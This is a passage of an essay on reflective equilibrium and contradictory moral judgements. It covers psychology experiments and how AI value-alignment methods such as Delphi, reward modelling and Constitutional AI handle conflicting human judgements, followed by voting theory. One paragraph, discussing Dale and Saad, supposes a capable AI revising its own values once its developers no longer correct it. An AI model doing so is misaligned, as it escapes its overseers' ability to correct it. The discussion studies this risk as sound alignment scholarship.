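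Other results show more clearly that comparing the cases matters. In the second experiment, Barak-Corren and colleagues asked people who had chosen to do nothing what they would choose if doing nothing were impossible. Of these 62 people, 37 chose to drop the man and 20 to divert the boxcar. In a third experiment, with 330 people, diverting got a higher moral rating than dropping among those who saw only one case, at 6.0 against 5.0 out of 10. Those who compared the cases rated dropping as slightly more moral, by 0.45 of a point on a scale from −5 to 5.

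Approving of Divert but not of Drop is a contradiction only if you also hold a belief much like B, that no difference between the cases matters. Barak-Corren and colleagues think people struggle to name the difference. In a 2006 study by Fiery Cushman and others, only a small minority of people clearly appealed to the intention principle when asked to justify such a pair of judgements. People who compare cases may therefore prefer a principle they can easily put into words. But an easily stated principle can still be false. For example, "Never lie" is easier to state than a rule with the right exceptions.

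The people who changed their minds also did so in different ways. Some seem to have given up their approval of diverting, while a few may have given up their objection to dropping. This gives little reason to hope that ordinary people would settle the dispute between Helen and Paul by resolving contradictions in one direction.

### When the other beliefs move too

Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell argued in a 2016 review that people usually reach a moral verdict by adjusting all the relevant beliefs to fit together, rather than changing one and leaving the rest alone. On their account, beliefs that support the verdict become stronger and those that oppose it become weaker. In an experiment that Holyoak and Dan Simon published in 1999, people decided an invented libel case. Afterwards they agreed more than before with general claims that favoured their verdict, and less with claims that went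 against it.

If moral beliefs shift this way, a person who has resolved a contradiction will find that her other beliefs support her choice. The choice itself produced some of that support, though she may take it as confirmation. In the witness model, several witnesses have changed their stories after hearing the verdict. To judge how much support she really had, she would need to know what she thought about each question before she saw how it bore on the others.

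### What a philosophy course changes

Rawls had in mind more reflection than a few minutes with an online dilemma allows. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (2023), Oktar, Lerner and colleagues compared 137 students taking an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton with 62 who were not taking it. At the beginning and end of the semester, each student used a seven-point scale to rate the morality of actions such as eating meat. One of the twelve actions in the analysis was buying luxuries instead of giving to charity, which is close to C, and the course discussed it using Singer's 1972 article.

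Across all the controversies, the philosophy students' views changed by about a quarter of a point more than the other students' did, and their confidence also rose more. They reported relying more on deliberation and less on intuition than before. Students who came to rely more on deliberation were more likely to become confident of their views, but no more likely to change them. Those who came to rely less on intuition were more likely to change their views.

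These are averages over many issues, and the students chose their own courses, although the two groups began with similar views and attitudes to reasoning. The main result measures how far views moved, not in which direction, so it does not show whether the course led students to reject C. It fits the idea that people revise a belief when they lose trust in its source, as Helen did. But deliberation was also associated with greater confidence, which is worrying. A student may feel surer because she has found good arguments for her view, or because she has spent a semester finding arguments for whatever she already thought.

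### How firm are the starting judgements?

In a Swedish experiment, people defended moral positions they had rejected minutes earlier. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (*Lifting the Veil of Morality*, 2012) stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a questionnaire on a clipboard, with twelve moral statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles, and others rated topical issues such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

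When people turned back to the first page on the clipboard, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the board, exposing a new version underneath. The ratings were the same, but two of the statements now had the opposite meaning. A person who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to agree that it should be permitted to. The experimenters asked people to read three statements aloud, including the two reversed ones, and explain their ratings.

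Hall and colleagues counted anyone who later claimed to have noticed something odd as having detected the change. Even so, people missed more than half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed position. Based on ratings of the transcripts by three people who did not know the original answers, 53% of participants argued unequivocally against their own original view at least once.

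A lack of real opinions doesn't seem to explain why these people missed the reversals. The average undetected reversal moved a rating by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and people missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had marked 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than the rest. But people were more likely to notice a reversal when their rating was more extreme, so how strongly they feel about a particular statement is some indication of how firmly they hold it.

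Misplaced trust in the questionnaire may explain part of this. People sometimes tick the wrong box, and someone who sees a rating in her own handwriting may assume that she had a reason for it. But that would not explain why she could supply the reason so readily. If people can argue convincingly for a position minutes after rejecting it, their ability to defend a belief is weak evidence that they held it for the reason they give, or that it is true. This applies to Paul, who found his theory of fair shares only after he needed a way to keep C, and equally to Helen, who could probably have defended C if she had wanted to.

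Order and wording affect professional philosophers' judgements too. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested them on trolley cases and on a problem about a disease outbreak. In that problem, people tend to choose a safe policy when the outcomes are described as lives saved and a risky one when the same outcomes are described as deaths. The philosophers were no less susceptible to these effects than other academics. Making them wait and encouraging them to consider different versions of the scenario did not reduce the effects. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed these findings.

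The order in which people consider cases can affect which of their conflicting beliefs they give up. Barak-Corren and colleagues cite several studies in which people judged diverting a trolley more harshly if they had first considered pushing someone in front of it. They seem to carry their disapproval over from the earlier case. Someone who gives up her approval of diverting may therefore have done so because a teacher presented the pushing case first.

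### Using instability to choose

Unstable judgements are hard to rely on, but their instability can help someone choose between beliefs she holds with equal confidence. Suppose the person who starts with a credence of 0.8 in each of A, B and C discovers that she accepts C whenever she thinks about shopping first and rejects it whenever she thinks about the pond first. She is right in only one of the two orders, so her verdict on C gives her no reason to put its probability above 0.5. If her verdicts on A and B are steady, C is the belief to give up, just as it would be if she had learned that C had a discreditable origin.

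Less extreme instability gives a weaker reason. If order changed her verdicts on half the questions of some kind, she could be right about such questions at most 75% of the time, even if all her steady verdicts were correct. A credence of 0.8 in a verdict on such a question, with nothing else to support it, would be slightly too high.

She would still have to find out which of her own judgements are unstable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which trolley cases are presented affects people's answers, but this doesn't show whether it affected hers. She could judge the same case on different days and in different settings, though she might remember her earlier answer and repeat it. Stability is also a poor guide to truth, because a belief that everyone learned in childhood may be steady and false, as the citizen's belief in slavery probably was.

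Defenders of reflective equilibrium can include such findings in their background theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Samuel Freeman's remark that Rawls took great care to make his principles fit with psychology. Someone who knows about order effects can consider cases in more than one order and give less weight to any judgement that changes. The philosophers who paused to reflect were not told to do this, so their failure shows that a short period of thought does not remove these effects, but not that people cannot correct for an effect they know about.

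In the lecture notes *Against Reflective Equilibrium?*, Stephen Butterfill draws on Joshua Greene's work to argue that our immediate moral judgements come from mental processes that trade accuracy for speed. These processes work well enough in familiar situations but will predictably go wrong in some unfamiliar ones, and we often cannot tell which. If we use reflective equilibrium to find principles that fit these judgements, we will build the errors into the principles. Butterfill compares the result to Aristotle's physics, which systematized people's everyday expectations about moving objects and was useful within limits, but wrong.

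Butterfill also sets out several possible replies. The evidence for separate fast and slow processes may be weaker than the argument needs. Peter Railton argues that fast processes can learn, so they may be reliable in new situations. Scanlon would deny that the method only generalizes immediate reactions, because it admits every kind of consideration that might justify a belief. A defender could also say that judgements about unfamiliar cases do not count as considered judgements. Butterfill answers that this would leave the method with almost nothing interesting to work on.

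Scanlon's reply is the strongest, since people corrected Aristotle's physics using their own fallible eyes and reasoning. But they could check their corrections against how objects actually move, whereas Helen can check hers only against her other moral judgements, and psychologists have tested few of those. She can correct the biases psychologists have discovered, but she will keep the others.

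## Can a machine learn values from moral judgements that contradict one another?

Developers who want an AI system to act on the right values, a goal known as value alignment, often train it on human moral judgements. Those judgements contradict one another, just as Helen's and Paul's do. The developers therefore have to decide, openly or through their choice of method, which judgements the system should learn from and which it should treat as mistakes.

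### The dispute over Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million judgements from crowdworkers to predict how people would judge everyday actions. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On examples it had not seen, its answers matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time, but they were not always consistent with one another. It classed practising the drums as okay at 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and genocide as wrong except "if it creates jobs". Delphi is now dated, but the debate about it set out the problem clearly.

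In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) objected to the whole project of training machines to make moral judgements. They argued that any system that outputs such judgements is prescribing what people ought to do, whatever its makers intend. Conflicting judgements in a survey can show that people disagree, but they cannot serve as an ethics. In their view, praising the diversity of Delphi's training data amounts to saying that an ideal ethical model should contradict itself.

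Jiang and colleagues replied that this is a philosophical mistake, because a finished moral theory has to be consistent but the judgements we build it from do not have to be. They pointed out that wide reflective equilibrium also starts from inconsistent judgements. They granted that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies in the way that method requires, and claimed only that inconsistency among the starting judgements is no obstacle in principle.

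The reply is right about the logic, since dropping any one of A, B and C leaves a consistent set. But because any of them could go, the reply doesn't address Reeve's objection, which is about which judgements deserve to be kept. A program that deleted judgements at random until no contradiction remained would also turn inconsistent inputs into consistent outputs, and nobody would trust the result. Delphi was trained to match the answers crowdworkers gave, so where they disagreed, it tended to give the more common answer.

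Jiang and colleagues also argued that Delphi only describes what people think, as the World Values Survey does, and that nobody should use it to make decisions. Reeve's objection doesn't apply to a description, just as it doesn't apply to Rawls's "kind of psychology". But this defence doesn't help developers who want a system to act on what it has learned.

They also suggested that a moral realist could compare Delphi's training to averaging many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar. Talat and colleagues reject a similar comparison, with guesses at the weight of an ox, because morality, unlike the ox's weight, has no single answer that we can check. A realist would say that moral questions do have answers. The more serious problem is that nobody has been able to check moral judgements against those answers. We trust the average guess at an ox's weight because people have weighed oxen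 and found that the guesses fall on both sides of the true weight.

### What the later version changed

The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), makes more modest claims. It presents Delphi as a predictor of American participants' judgements and states that Delphi "does not complete both ends of reflective equilibrium". The reply to Talat and colleagues no longer appears in the main text.

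It also adds a system, Delphi-Hybrid, that handles contradictions. Given a description of an action, the system collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole description, on paraphrases of it and on its parts. It adds verdicts from rules based on ten moral principles, such as "do not kill", that the philosopher Bernard Gert thought most people implicitly use. It then marks which pairs of verdicts conflict and looks for the highest-scoring set to keep. Each verdict it keeps earns points according to its weight, and each conflicting pair earns one point unless it keeps both. Finally, it takes a majority vote among the remaining verdicts.

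Delphi's verdict on the whole description or a paraphrase has a weight of 3, and everything else has a weight of 1. Suppose Delphi's verdict is that an action is okay, while four verdicts with a weight of 1 are that it is wrong. Keeping all five earns 7 points. Dropping Delphi's verdict earns 8, with 4 for the verdicts kept and 4 for the conflicts removed, so the system drops it. If Delphi's verdict had a weight of 5, keeping all five would earn 9 points and the system would keep it. The method is the same as in the theory of belief revision, except that weights replace the entrenchment ranking.

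Jiang and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on development data. Delphi-Hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on a set of difficult, morally charged cases and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones. But the correct answer for each difficult case was the one that most of five annotators gave. Delphi-Hybrid is better at finding a verdict that conflicts with the rest, which helps when Delphi approves of genocide, but it cannot find an error that the annotators share.

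### Contradiction as noise

Most developers use a statistical model that treats contradictions as noise, rather than looking for them. In the standard procedure, described in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025), people rank a language model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

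To turn rankings into scores, developers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a single value and says that the chance of someone preferring X to Y is

e^(value of X) / (e^(value of X) + e^(value of Y))

If two options have equal values, people choose each half the time. The larger the difference, the more often they choose the better one.

Suppose a developer asks someone a hundred times whether she may buy the luxury (belief C), and she says yes 70 times and no 30 times. The model fits these answers best if "yes" has a value 0.85 higher than "no", since the natural logarithm of 70/30 is 0.85. The model cannot represent her as holding two conflicting views, so it counts the 30 "no" answers as lapses from one underlying value. If the developer builds a system that always picks the option with the higher value, it will treat C as true every time.

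Perhaps C is true and she answers correctly 70% of the time, or perhaps C is false and she answers correctly 30% of the time. Both explanations give exactly the same probability to 70 yeses and 30 noes, so further answers can't tell us which is right. If we assume that she is right more often than not, and that her errors are independent, her answers support C. With an accuracy of 70%, the odds are about 500 trillion to one. The assumption that she is usually right is the truth presupposition in statistical form. The witness model needs the same two assumptions, although here one person gives all the testimony.

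The assumption that her errors are independent is as doubtful as the assumption that she is usually right. She may have said yes whenever the developer mentioned shopping first and no whenever he mentioned the pond first. In that case, the 70 yeses show only that he more often mentioned shopping first. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, discuss the same weakness in methods that infer people's goals from their actions. These methods usually assume "noisy rationality", meaning that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. If someone makes the same mistake repeatedly, these methods learn it as a preference.

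The Bradley-Terry model also resolves contradictions between answers to different questions, though no one has chosen how it should. Suppose a developer asks someone to choose between saving a near child, saving a distant child and keeping the price of a pair of shoes, two options at a time. She picks the near child over the money 95% of the time, in line with A. She picks the money over the distant child 60% of the time, in line with C. She picks each child half the time when choosing between the two, in line with B. No three values can reproduce all these answers, so fitting the model produces the three that come closest.

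| Choice | Her answers | Fit if she answers each question equally often | Fit if she answers the money or distant child question ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near child over money (A) | 95% | 76% | 70% |
| Near child over distant child (B is 50%) | 50% | 69% | 75% |
| Money over distant child (C) | 60% | 41% | 57% |

If she answers all three questions equally often, the distant child gets a higher value than the money, and a system trained on these values would reject C. If she answers the question about the distant child ten times as often, the money gets the higher value, so the system would keep C, and the fit departs further from B. Her opinions are the same in both cases, so the developer, probably without noticing, has decided between Helen's conclusion and something closer to Paul's by choosing how many questions of each kind to ask.

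### Can behaviour show which judgements are errors?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a developer cannot work out from behaviour alone which of a person's choices are mistakes. They model a person as a reward function, which specifies how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and contains all her rationality and biases. The developer has to infer both from what she does.

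For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever reward function it is given. Suppose someone always buys the luxury and never gives the money to save a child. Here are four explanations.

| What she values | How she turns values into actions |
|---|---|
| The luxury more than the child | She does what she values most |
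| The child more than the luxury | She does what she values least |
| Neither | She buys luxuries whatever she values |
| The child more than the luxury | She does what she values most, except in shops, where temptation wins |

All four fit everything she has done or would do in any possible situation. Asking her doesn't help, because her answer is also behaviour. Someone who always does the opposite of what she values would also say the opposite.

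We would normally prefer the simplest explanation, but the paper's main result is that simplicity doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. To get from the first row of the table to the second, we reverse the sign of the values and what the planner does with them, which adds almost nothing to the program. So any sensible explanation of what a person does has a rival of about the same length in which she wants the opposite. The first three explanations are also among the simplest possible, because they add little to a description of what she does. The fourth, which most of us would find more believable, also has to specify when temptation wins and how strongly.

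Parts of this argument fall short of proof. One could design an artificial programming language in which the believable explanation was the shortest, so the result holds only for languages that can briefly express operations like reversing a sign. Armstrong and Mindermann also give only informal arguments that the believable explanation is complex. But the reversal is enough to prevent the developer from determining what the person wants, since it leaves two opposite accounts.

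The theorem describes an inconsistent set of three beliefs: that she values the child more, that she does what she values most, and that she buys the luxury. We can observe that she buys the luxury, but we cannot decide by logic alone which of the other two beliefs to give up. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they go wrong, and that no amount of observation can supply these assumptions. They mention reflective equilibrium as one of several attempts to find a person's real values, and call all of these attempts underdefined and disputed.

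People judge each other's motives every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share normative assumptions, and they suggest building a system on our agreement about when someone is being irrational. This is a sensible place to start, since nearly everyone would choose the first or last row of the table over the other two. But people disagree in the very cases where agreement would be useful. Helen would call the purchase a lapse, while Paul would call it a reasonable choice.

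In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner from data, starting by assuming that people are roughly rational. This worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the approximations it required reduced accuracy by more than learning the planner improved it. They recommended a middle course that builds in some of what psychologists know about human biases. That makes the normative assumptions more realistic, though a psychologist who calls something a bias has already judged what the person should have done.

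### When people change their answers

Developers usually ask each person a moral question once. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler and colleagues asked the same people, in ten sessions over two weeks, which of two patients should receive a kidney. In controversial cases, people changed their answers between about 10% and 18% of the time. A 2025 study by Vijay Keswani and colleagues, with more than 400 participants, found a similar range of 6% to 20%. It also found that the pattern in some people's answers changed, and that simple models became worse at predicting answers as time passed.

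The size of these changes is compatible with the noise model. Someone with a settled view who slips 10% of the time will give two different answers to a repeated question 18% of the time. But a real change of mind looks much the same in the data. Suppose Helen accepts C in five sessions, thinks about the pond, and rejects C in the next five. A developer who averages her answers will record that she is undecided, although she was sure of her view at every session. If he uses only her latest answers, he will capture her change of mind, but also whatever mood she was in that week. He needs to know why she changed her answer, which a list of choices doesn't show.

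*Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers test moral reasoning in AI, points out that unstable human judgements also affect the tests. If the people who supplied the correct answers would now answer differently, a model's score depends partly on when the researchers asked them.

### Reflective equilibrium for language models

Since Delphi, developers have moved closer to the method its makers invoked. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, trains a language model to criticize and revise its own outputs using a written list of principles. Brophy argues that this kind of training resembles wide reflective equilibrium. Developers start with messy human judgements, filter them, propose principles to organize them, test the results and repeat. He thinks philosophers would recognize the procedure, although few of the engineers cite Rawls.

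Brophy also notes that in reflective equilibrium a firm judgement can overturn a principle, whereas in Constitutional AI, as he describes it, the principles are fixed and only the model's behaviour changes. He recommends allowing revision in both directions, with principles that carry heavy weight but remain open to change. He acknowledges other differences, including that a language model may not understand anything it outputs.

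Brophy's proposal would remove one arbitrary feature of the training, the rule that principles win whenever they clash with judgements. But it leaves the developers with Helen and Paul's problem. If people's feedback supports C and the written principles imply that C is false, two-way revision allows the developers to change either. Brophy considers Brandt's complaint that the starting judgements may have no credibility, and gives the usual answer that filtering and background theories can correct them. When several equilibria are possible, Brophy would compare them by their scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence. Simplicity would favour Helen's single principle over Paul's two, but the preference for simplicity still needs a defence.

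Jiaxin Wen and colleagues relied on coherence much more heavily in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). They gave a language model unlabelled questions and searched for the labels that fitted together best, meaning that the model could predict each label from all the others and the labels didn't logically contradict one another. They then trained the model on these labels. This worked about as well as training on the correct answers for checking solutions to school mathematics problems and for a test of common misconceptions. It worked better than training on labels from people for judging which of two responses was more helpful.

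This success depended on more than coherence, because the model had already learned a great deal about arithmetic and common misconceptions from its original training data. Its predictions were better than chance before the search began, so the labels had the starting credibility that agreement needs. When Wen and colleagues tested the method on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's earlier training made that way of sorting poems stand out.

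Applied to moral questions, the method should find whichever moral outlook is most prominent in what the model has read. That outlook may be good, but if we trained a model only on the writings of a slave-owning city, slavery would probably be acceptable under the most coherent labels, and the few texts against it would look like mistakes. For arithmetic, Wen and colleagues could check that the method had worked by comparing the labels with the right answers.

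### Should a model's moral views be consistent?

Several groups have tested whether language models contradict themselves on moral questions. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) told models to reason from one ethical theory at a time: deontology, which judges actions by rules; utilitarianism, which judges them by their results; or virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. For each theory and scenario, they asked three versions of a question, changing the framing slightly but not the situation. They translated the answers into formal logic, with the help of another AI system and human annotators, and checked each pair for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario.

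The three models tested were small, with between 7 and about 20 billion parameters, and well behind the leading models of 2026, so these figures don't describe the best current systems. Each set of answers also gives only three pairs to compare, so a high rate may come from only a few contradictions. Because the framings raised slightly different moral tensions, some of the contradictions may be like those of the people who agreed that all ducks lay eggs and then remembered that males don't.

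Kierans and colleagues report that in 2024 Nunes and others gave language models two standard questionnaires, one about abstract values and one about particular wrongs. The models' answers were consistent within each questionnaire but conflicted between them. People show a similar conflict when they endorse saving the most lives but condemn the surgeon in the Transplant case.

Nokhiz and colleagues argue that models need internal coherence before anyone can align them, because a system that can't represent its own commitments gives developers nothing stable to align. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues argue instead that models should be "reasonably" inconsistent (*Position*, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They distinguish six kinds of moral consistency and argue that, for each kind, a model would sometimes do better to be inconsistent. They consider consistency desirable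 but would allow exceptions when a model has a recognizable moral or contextual reason and makes it plain. They think tests that reward consistency without qualification are misguided and may do harm.

Both sides have a point, because how much conflict we can tolerate depends on how many judgements are involved. A model that answers millions of moral questions is like the writer of the preface, and we can tolerate some conflict among its answers. The case for tolerating it is much weaker in a small set such as A, B and C. If a model gives one user the answer that C is true and another the answer that C is false, and the users don't differ in any relevant way, it has misled one of them. A model that is uncertain whether Helen or Paul is right can be consistent by giving every user the same account of that uncertainty.

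Even so, a consistency test is a poor measure of a model's values. A model that approved of slavery in every framing would get a perfect score. Training a model to do well on such tests would make its answers consistent, but we have no reason to expect that it would remove the false answers rather than the true ones.

### Debunking and a machine that revises its values

The origins of moral judgements might show which ones a system should discount, if neither coherence nor frequency can. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what evolutionary debunking arguments mean for alignment. A sweeping debunking argument, like Street's, would discredit every value that developers might choose. It would also discredit the fallback of telling a system to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, because that choice rests on a value judgement too.

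Narrower arguments are more useful because developers could use them to filter judgements, for example by giving less weight to those that favour people's own group. Dale and Saad argue that developers can't avoid the issue by aiming only to satisfy human preferences. People may prefer that a system take account of the best evidence, including evidence about where their preferences came from. Constructivism doesn't remove the problem either, because a belief's evolutionary history still counts against the belief if people would give it up on learning that history.

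Dale and Saad also consider how a capable system might respond to debunking arguments on its own. If it first encounters them after training, it may change its values when its developers are no longer correcting it. Removing the arguments from its training data is unlikely to work, because their premises are scattered throughout human writing about biology and knowledge. Teaching it to ignore them may not work for long. If it learns to accept every debunking argument, it will soon abandon values it should have kept. Even if it learns to accept only the good ones, it may draw the wrong lesson from them. After correctly rejecting a bias against other species because the bias grew out of tribal feeling, it might reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason.

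This is a serious problem for Brophy's proposal. He wants a system's principles to remain open to revision, since fixed principles would preserve any errors its developers wrote into them. A system that can revise its principles can correct those errors, but it can also do what the citizen of the slave-owning city did and resolve a contradiction by giving up the one belief that was right. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which several moral views share influence over what a system does, so that no single argument can overturn everything. Developers would still have to decide which views to include and how much influence to give each.

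## Does pooling many people's judgements remove the difficulty?

Developers could leave these decisions to a poll of thousands of people, which might cancel out individual mistakes and produce values that no one person had chosen. But pooling can also create a contradiction even when each person's own beliefs are consistent.

### How a consistent group contradicts itself

Suppose a third person, Nora, joins Helen and Paul. Nora thinks helping strangers is admirable but never a duty, so she gives up A, the belief that you must save the child in the pond. Each of the three has made a different minimal repair and is consistent. They vote on the three beliefs separately.

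| | A: you must save the near child | B: no difference between the children matters | C: you may buy the luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | yes | yes | no |
| Paul | yes | no | yes |
| Nora | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

A majority accepts each of A, B and C, even though the three are inconsistent and no individual accepts them all. A model like Delphi, which tends to learn the most common answer to each question, would learn all three.

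Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if a contract was valid and he did what it forbade. Two of the three judges think the contract was valid, and two think he did what it forbade. But only one judge thinks both, so a majority votes that he is not liable. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

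The majority views can be inconsistent even though few people share Nora's view. Suppose 48% of the public agree with Helen, 48% with Paul and 4% with Nora. Then 96% accept A, 52% accept B and 52% accept C. If everyone holds one of these three positions, the majority views are inconsistent whenever each position has less than half the public's support.

### Why no voting rule avoids it

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered every rule that takes people's answers to a set of connected questions and returns answers for the group, and they set three conditions:

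- The rule works for any combination of views, as long as each person answers every question, is consistent, and accepts what follows from her answers.
- It doesn't matter who holds which view. If Helen and Paul swapped opinions, the group's answers would stay the same.
- The group's answer to each question depends only on how people answered that question, and in the same way for every question.

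They also required that the group's own answers be complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them. No rule can meet all these requirements if the group must judge two separate claims and also whether both are true.

Helen, Paul and Nora are enough to show why. Helen and Paul accept A, Helen and Nora accept B, and Paul and Nora accept that A and B are not both true. Each of these statements has two supporters, so under the conditions the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has to accept that A and B *are* both true, because it must answer every question, and so it has to accept A, which it has rejected.

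### What each way out gives up

Groups do make decisions, so they must be giving up at least one of these requirements. Many treat the questions differently, voting on some and deriving the answers to the rest. If the public votes on A and B, it has to reject C, as Helen does. If it votes on A and C, it has to reject B, as Paul does. If it votes on B and C, it has to reject A, even though 96% of people accept A.

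List and Pettit point out that the questions put to a vote must have logically independent answers, but that nothing else determines which questions to choose. One person may treat as a premise what another treats as a conclusion, as Singer and his critic did. Voting on premises can also lead to a result that nobody wants. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Most agree that the danger is serious, most that the device would work, and most that they could bear the loss of pay. But each employee rejects one of these claims, so all three oppose the purchase, even though the majority views together imply that they should make it.

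The group could vote only on the conclusion. In our example it would then keep C by 52% to 48%, but without an agreed reason, because A and B would still have majorities against it.

It could also accept only what a large enough majority supports. List and Pettit report that with three questions, a threshold of more than two thirds guarantees consistency. The public would then accept A and have no view on B or C. That accurately describes where people stand, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether buying the luxury is permissible.

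Another way out is to give one person, or a small board, the power to settle conflicts. List and Pettit think company directors often have this role. The group could also talk until its members' views vary less. Suppose we can line people up from left to right so that the supporters of each claim are all at one end. With an odd number of people, the majority's views will then match those of the person in the middle, so they will be consistent if that person's are. Helen, Paul and Nora can't be lined up this way, because each is alone in rejecting one belief, so all three would have to stand at an end. If discussion persuaded Nora to accept A, the problem would disappear, but then discussion would have settled which belief she gives up.

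All these rules restore consistency, but whoever picks the rule helps decide which judgement the group gives up. Helen has a reason to propose a vote on A and B, and Paul has a reason to propose one on A and C.

List and Pettit deal only with yes-or-no judgements. If people report credences instead, averaging never creates a contradiction. When each person's degrees of disbelief in A, B and C add up to at least 1, so do the averages. If everyone in the example is certain of her position, the average credences are 0.96 in A and 0.52 in both B and C, so the average degrees of disbelief add up to exactly 1. But the group resembles a single person who is equally unsure of B and C, so it still has no reason to drop one and keep the other.

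### Does a majority tend to be right?

Even where a vote produces no contradiction, we need a reason to think the majority is right. The best-known reason is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it concerns a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. Suppose every voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

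| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 16% | 0.1% |

Independent votes are like tosses of a slightly biased coin. The bias hardly shows in a few tosses, but in a thousand the more likely side almost always comes up more often. The bottom row shows that this also happens when each person is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so a developer who replaced 101 such people with 1,001 would make the majority less reliable.

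The theorem therefore assumes better-than-chance judgement and independent error, the same two assumptions we needed when one person's beliefs agreed. Our divided public shows that these assumptions can't always hold. Suppose 520 of 1,000 people accept B. If each had an independent 55% chance of being right and we began with even odds, the vote would put the odds on B at about 3,000 to 1. The vote on C would do the same for C, and the odds on A would be higher still. But A, B and C can't all be true. If people were independent and better than chance on all three questions, the majority of a large public would almost certainly be right about each of them, and so would almost never contradict itself. When it does contradict itself, we have strong evidence that at least one assumption has failed on at least one question. We don't learn which question, so the majority is in the same position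 as Polemarchus.

Independence is the easier assumption to break. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but their votes can still have common causes. The encyclopedia mentions shared evidence, language and concepts. Thrasymachus' rulers would be another common cause, since everyone they educated would tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a shared upbringing guides people well on 60% of moral questions, where each person is right 75% of the time, and misleads them on the other 40%, where each is right only 25% of the time. Each person is then right 55% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, a majority of 101 people would be right 84% of the time. But because they tend to err on the same questions, the majority is nearly always right where their upbringing helps and nearly always wrong where it misleads. It is therefore right about 60% of the time,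 and adding more people with the same upbringing would not improve on that.

In 2013 Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for common causes. Larger groups still do better in this version, provided that helpful circumstances are at least as common as equally misleading ones, but their reliability levels off below certainty. According to the encyclopedia, it is also hard to defend both of Condorcet's assumptions at once. We can plausibly treat people's errors as independent only if we consider people with the same upbringing and evidence, so that these no longer make their votes vary together. But if that upbringing was misleading, they are no longer better than chance.

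Polling people with different upbringings should help, because different rulers would teach different errors. The largest attempt is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people judged whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, describe its results, which contain more than 40 million data points. People all over the world shared nine preferences, including sparing humans rather than animals, more people rather than fewer, the young rather than the old, and people of high social status rather than low. On Thrasymachus's view, societies with very different cultures would all teach this last preference, because powerful people everywhere benefit from it. So relying on judgements shared across cultures removes the errors peculiar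 to one society, but not the errors that most societies have a reason to teach or that evolution gave to everyone.

The theorem also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. According to the encyclopedia, this doesn't require moral realism. Constructivists can use the theorem too, as long as whatever makes a moral claim true was in place before the group decided. But someone who thinks the vote itself makes the answer right can't also use the theorem as evidence that the voters found it.

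### Reflecting before or after the count

Several philosophers have proposed combining public judgements with reflection, but their proposals differ over which comes first, and the order can change the result. If Helen, Paul and Nora each reflect and then vote on C, they keep it by two votes to one. But if they first pool their judgements about A and B, and someone then works out what follows, they give C up.

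For Norman Daniels, each person first seeks her own equilibrium, and we then look for agreement among the results. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, reports that Daniels refused to start only from judgements that most people share, because doing so would seek consensus too early and exclude too much. When people still disagree after reflecting, his method gives no way to settle the conflict. Baderin objects that nobody ever finishes reflecting, so it is unclear when we should compare the results. And once people find that they disagree, they will go back over the steps that led to their different views, so comparing views becomes part of reflection.

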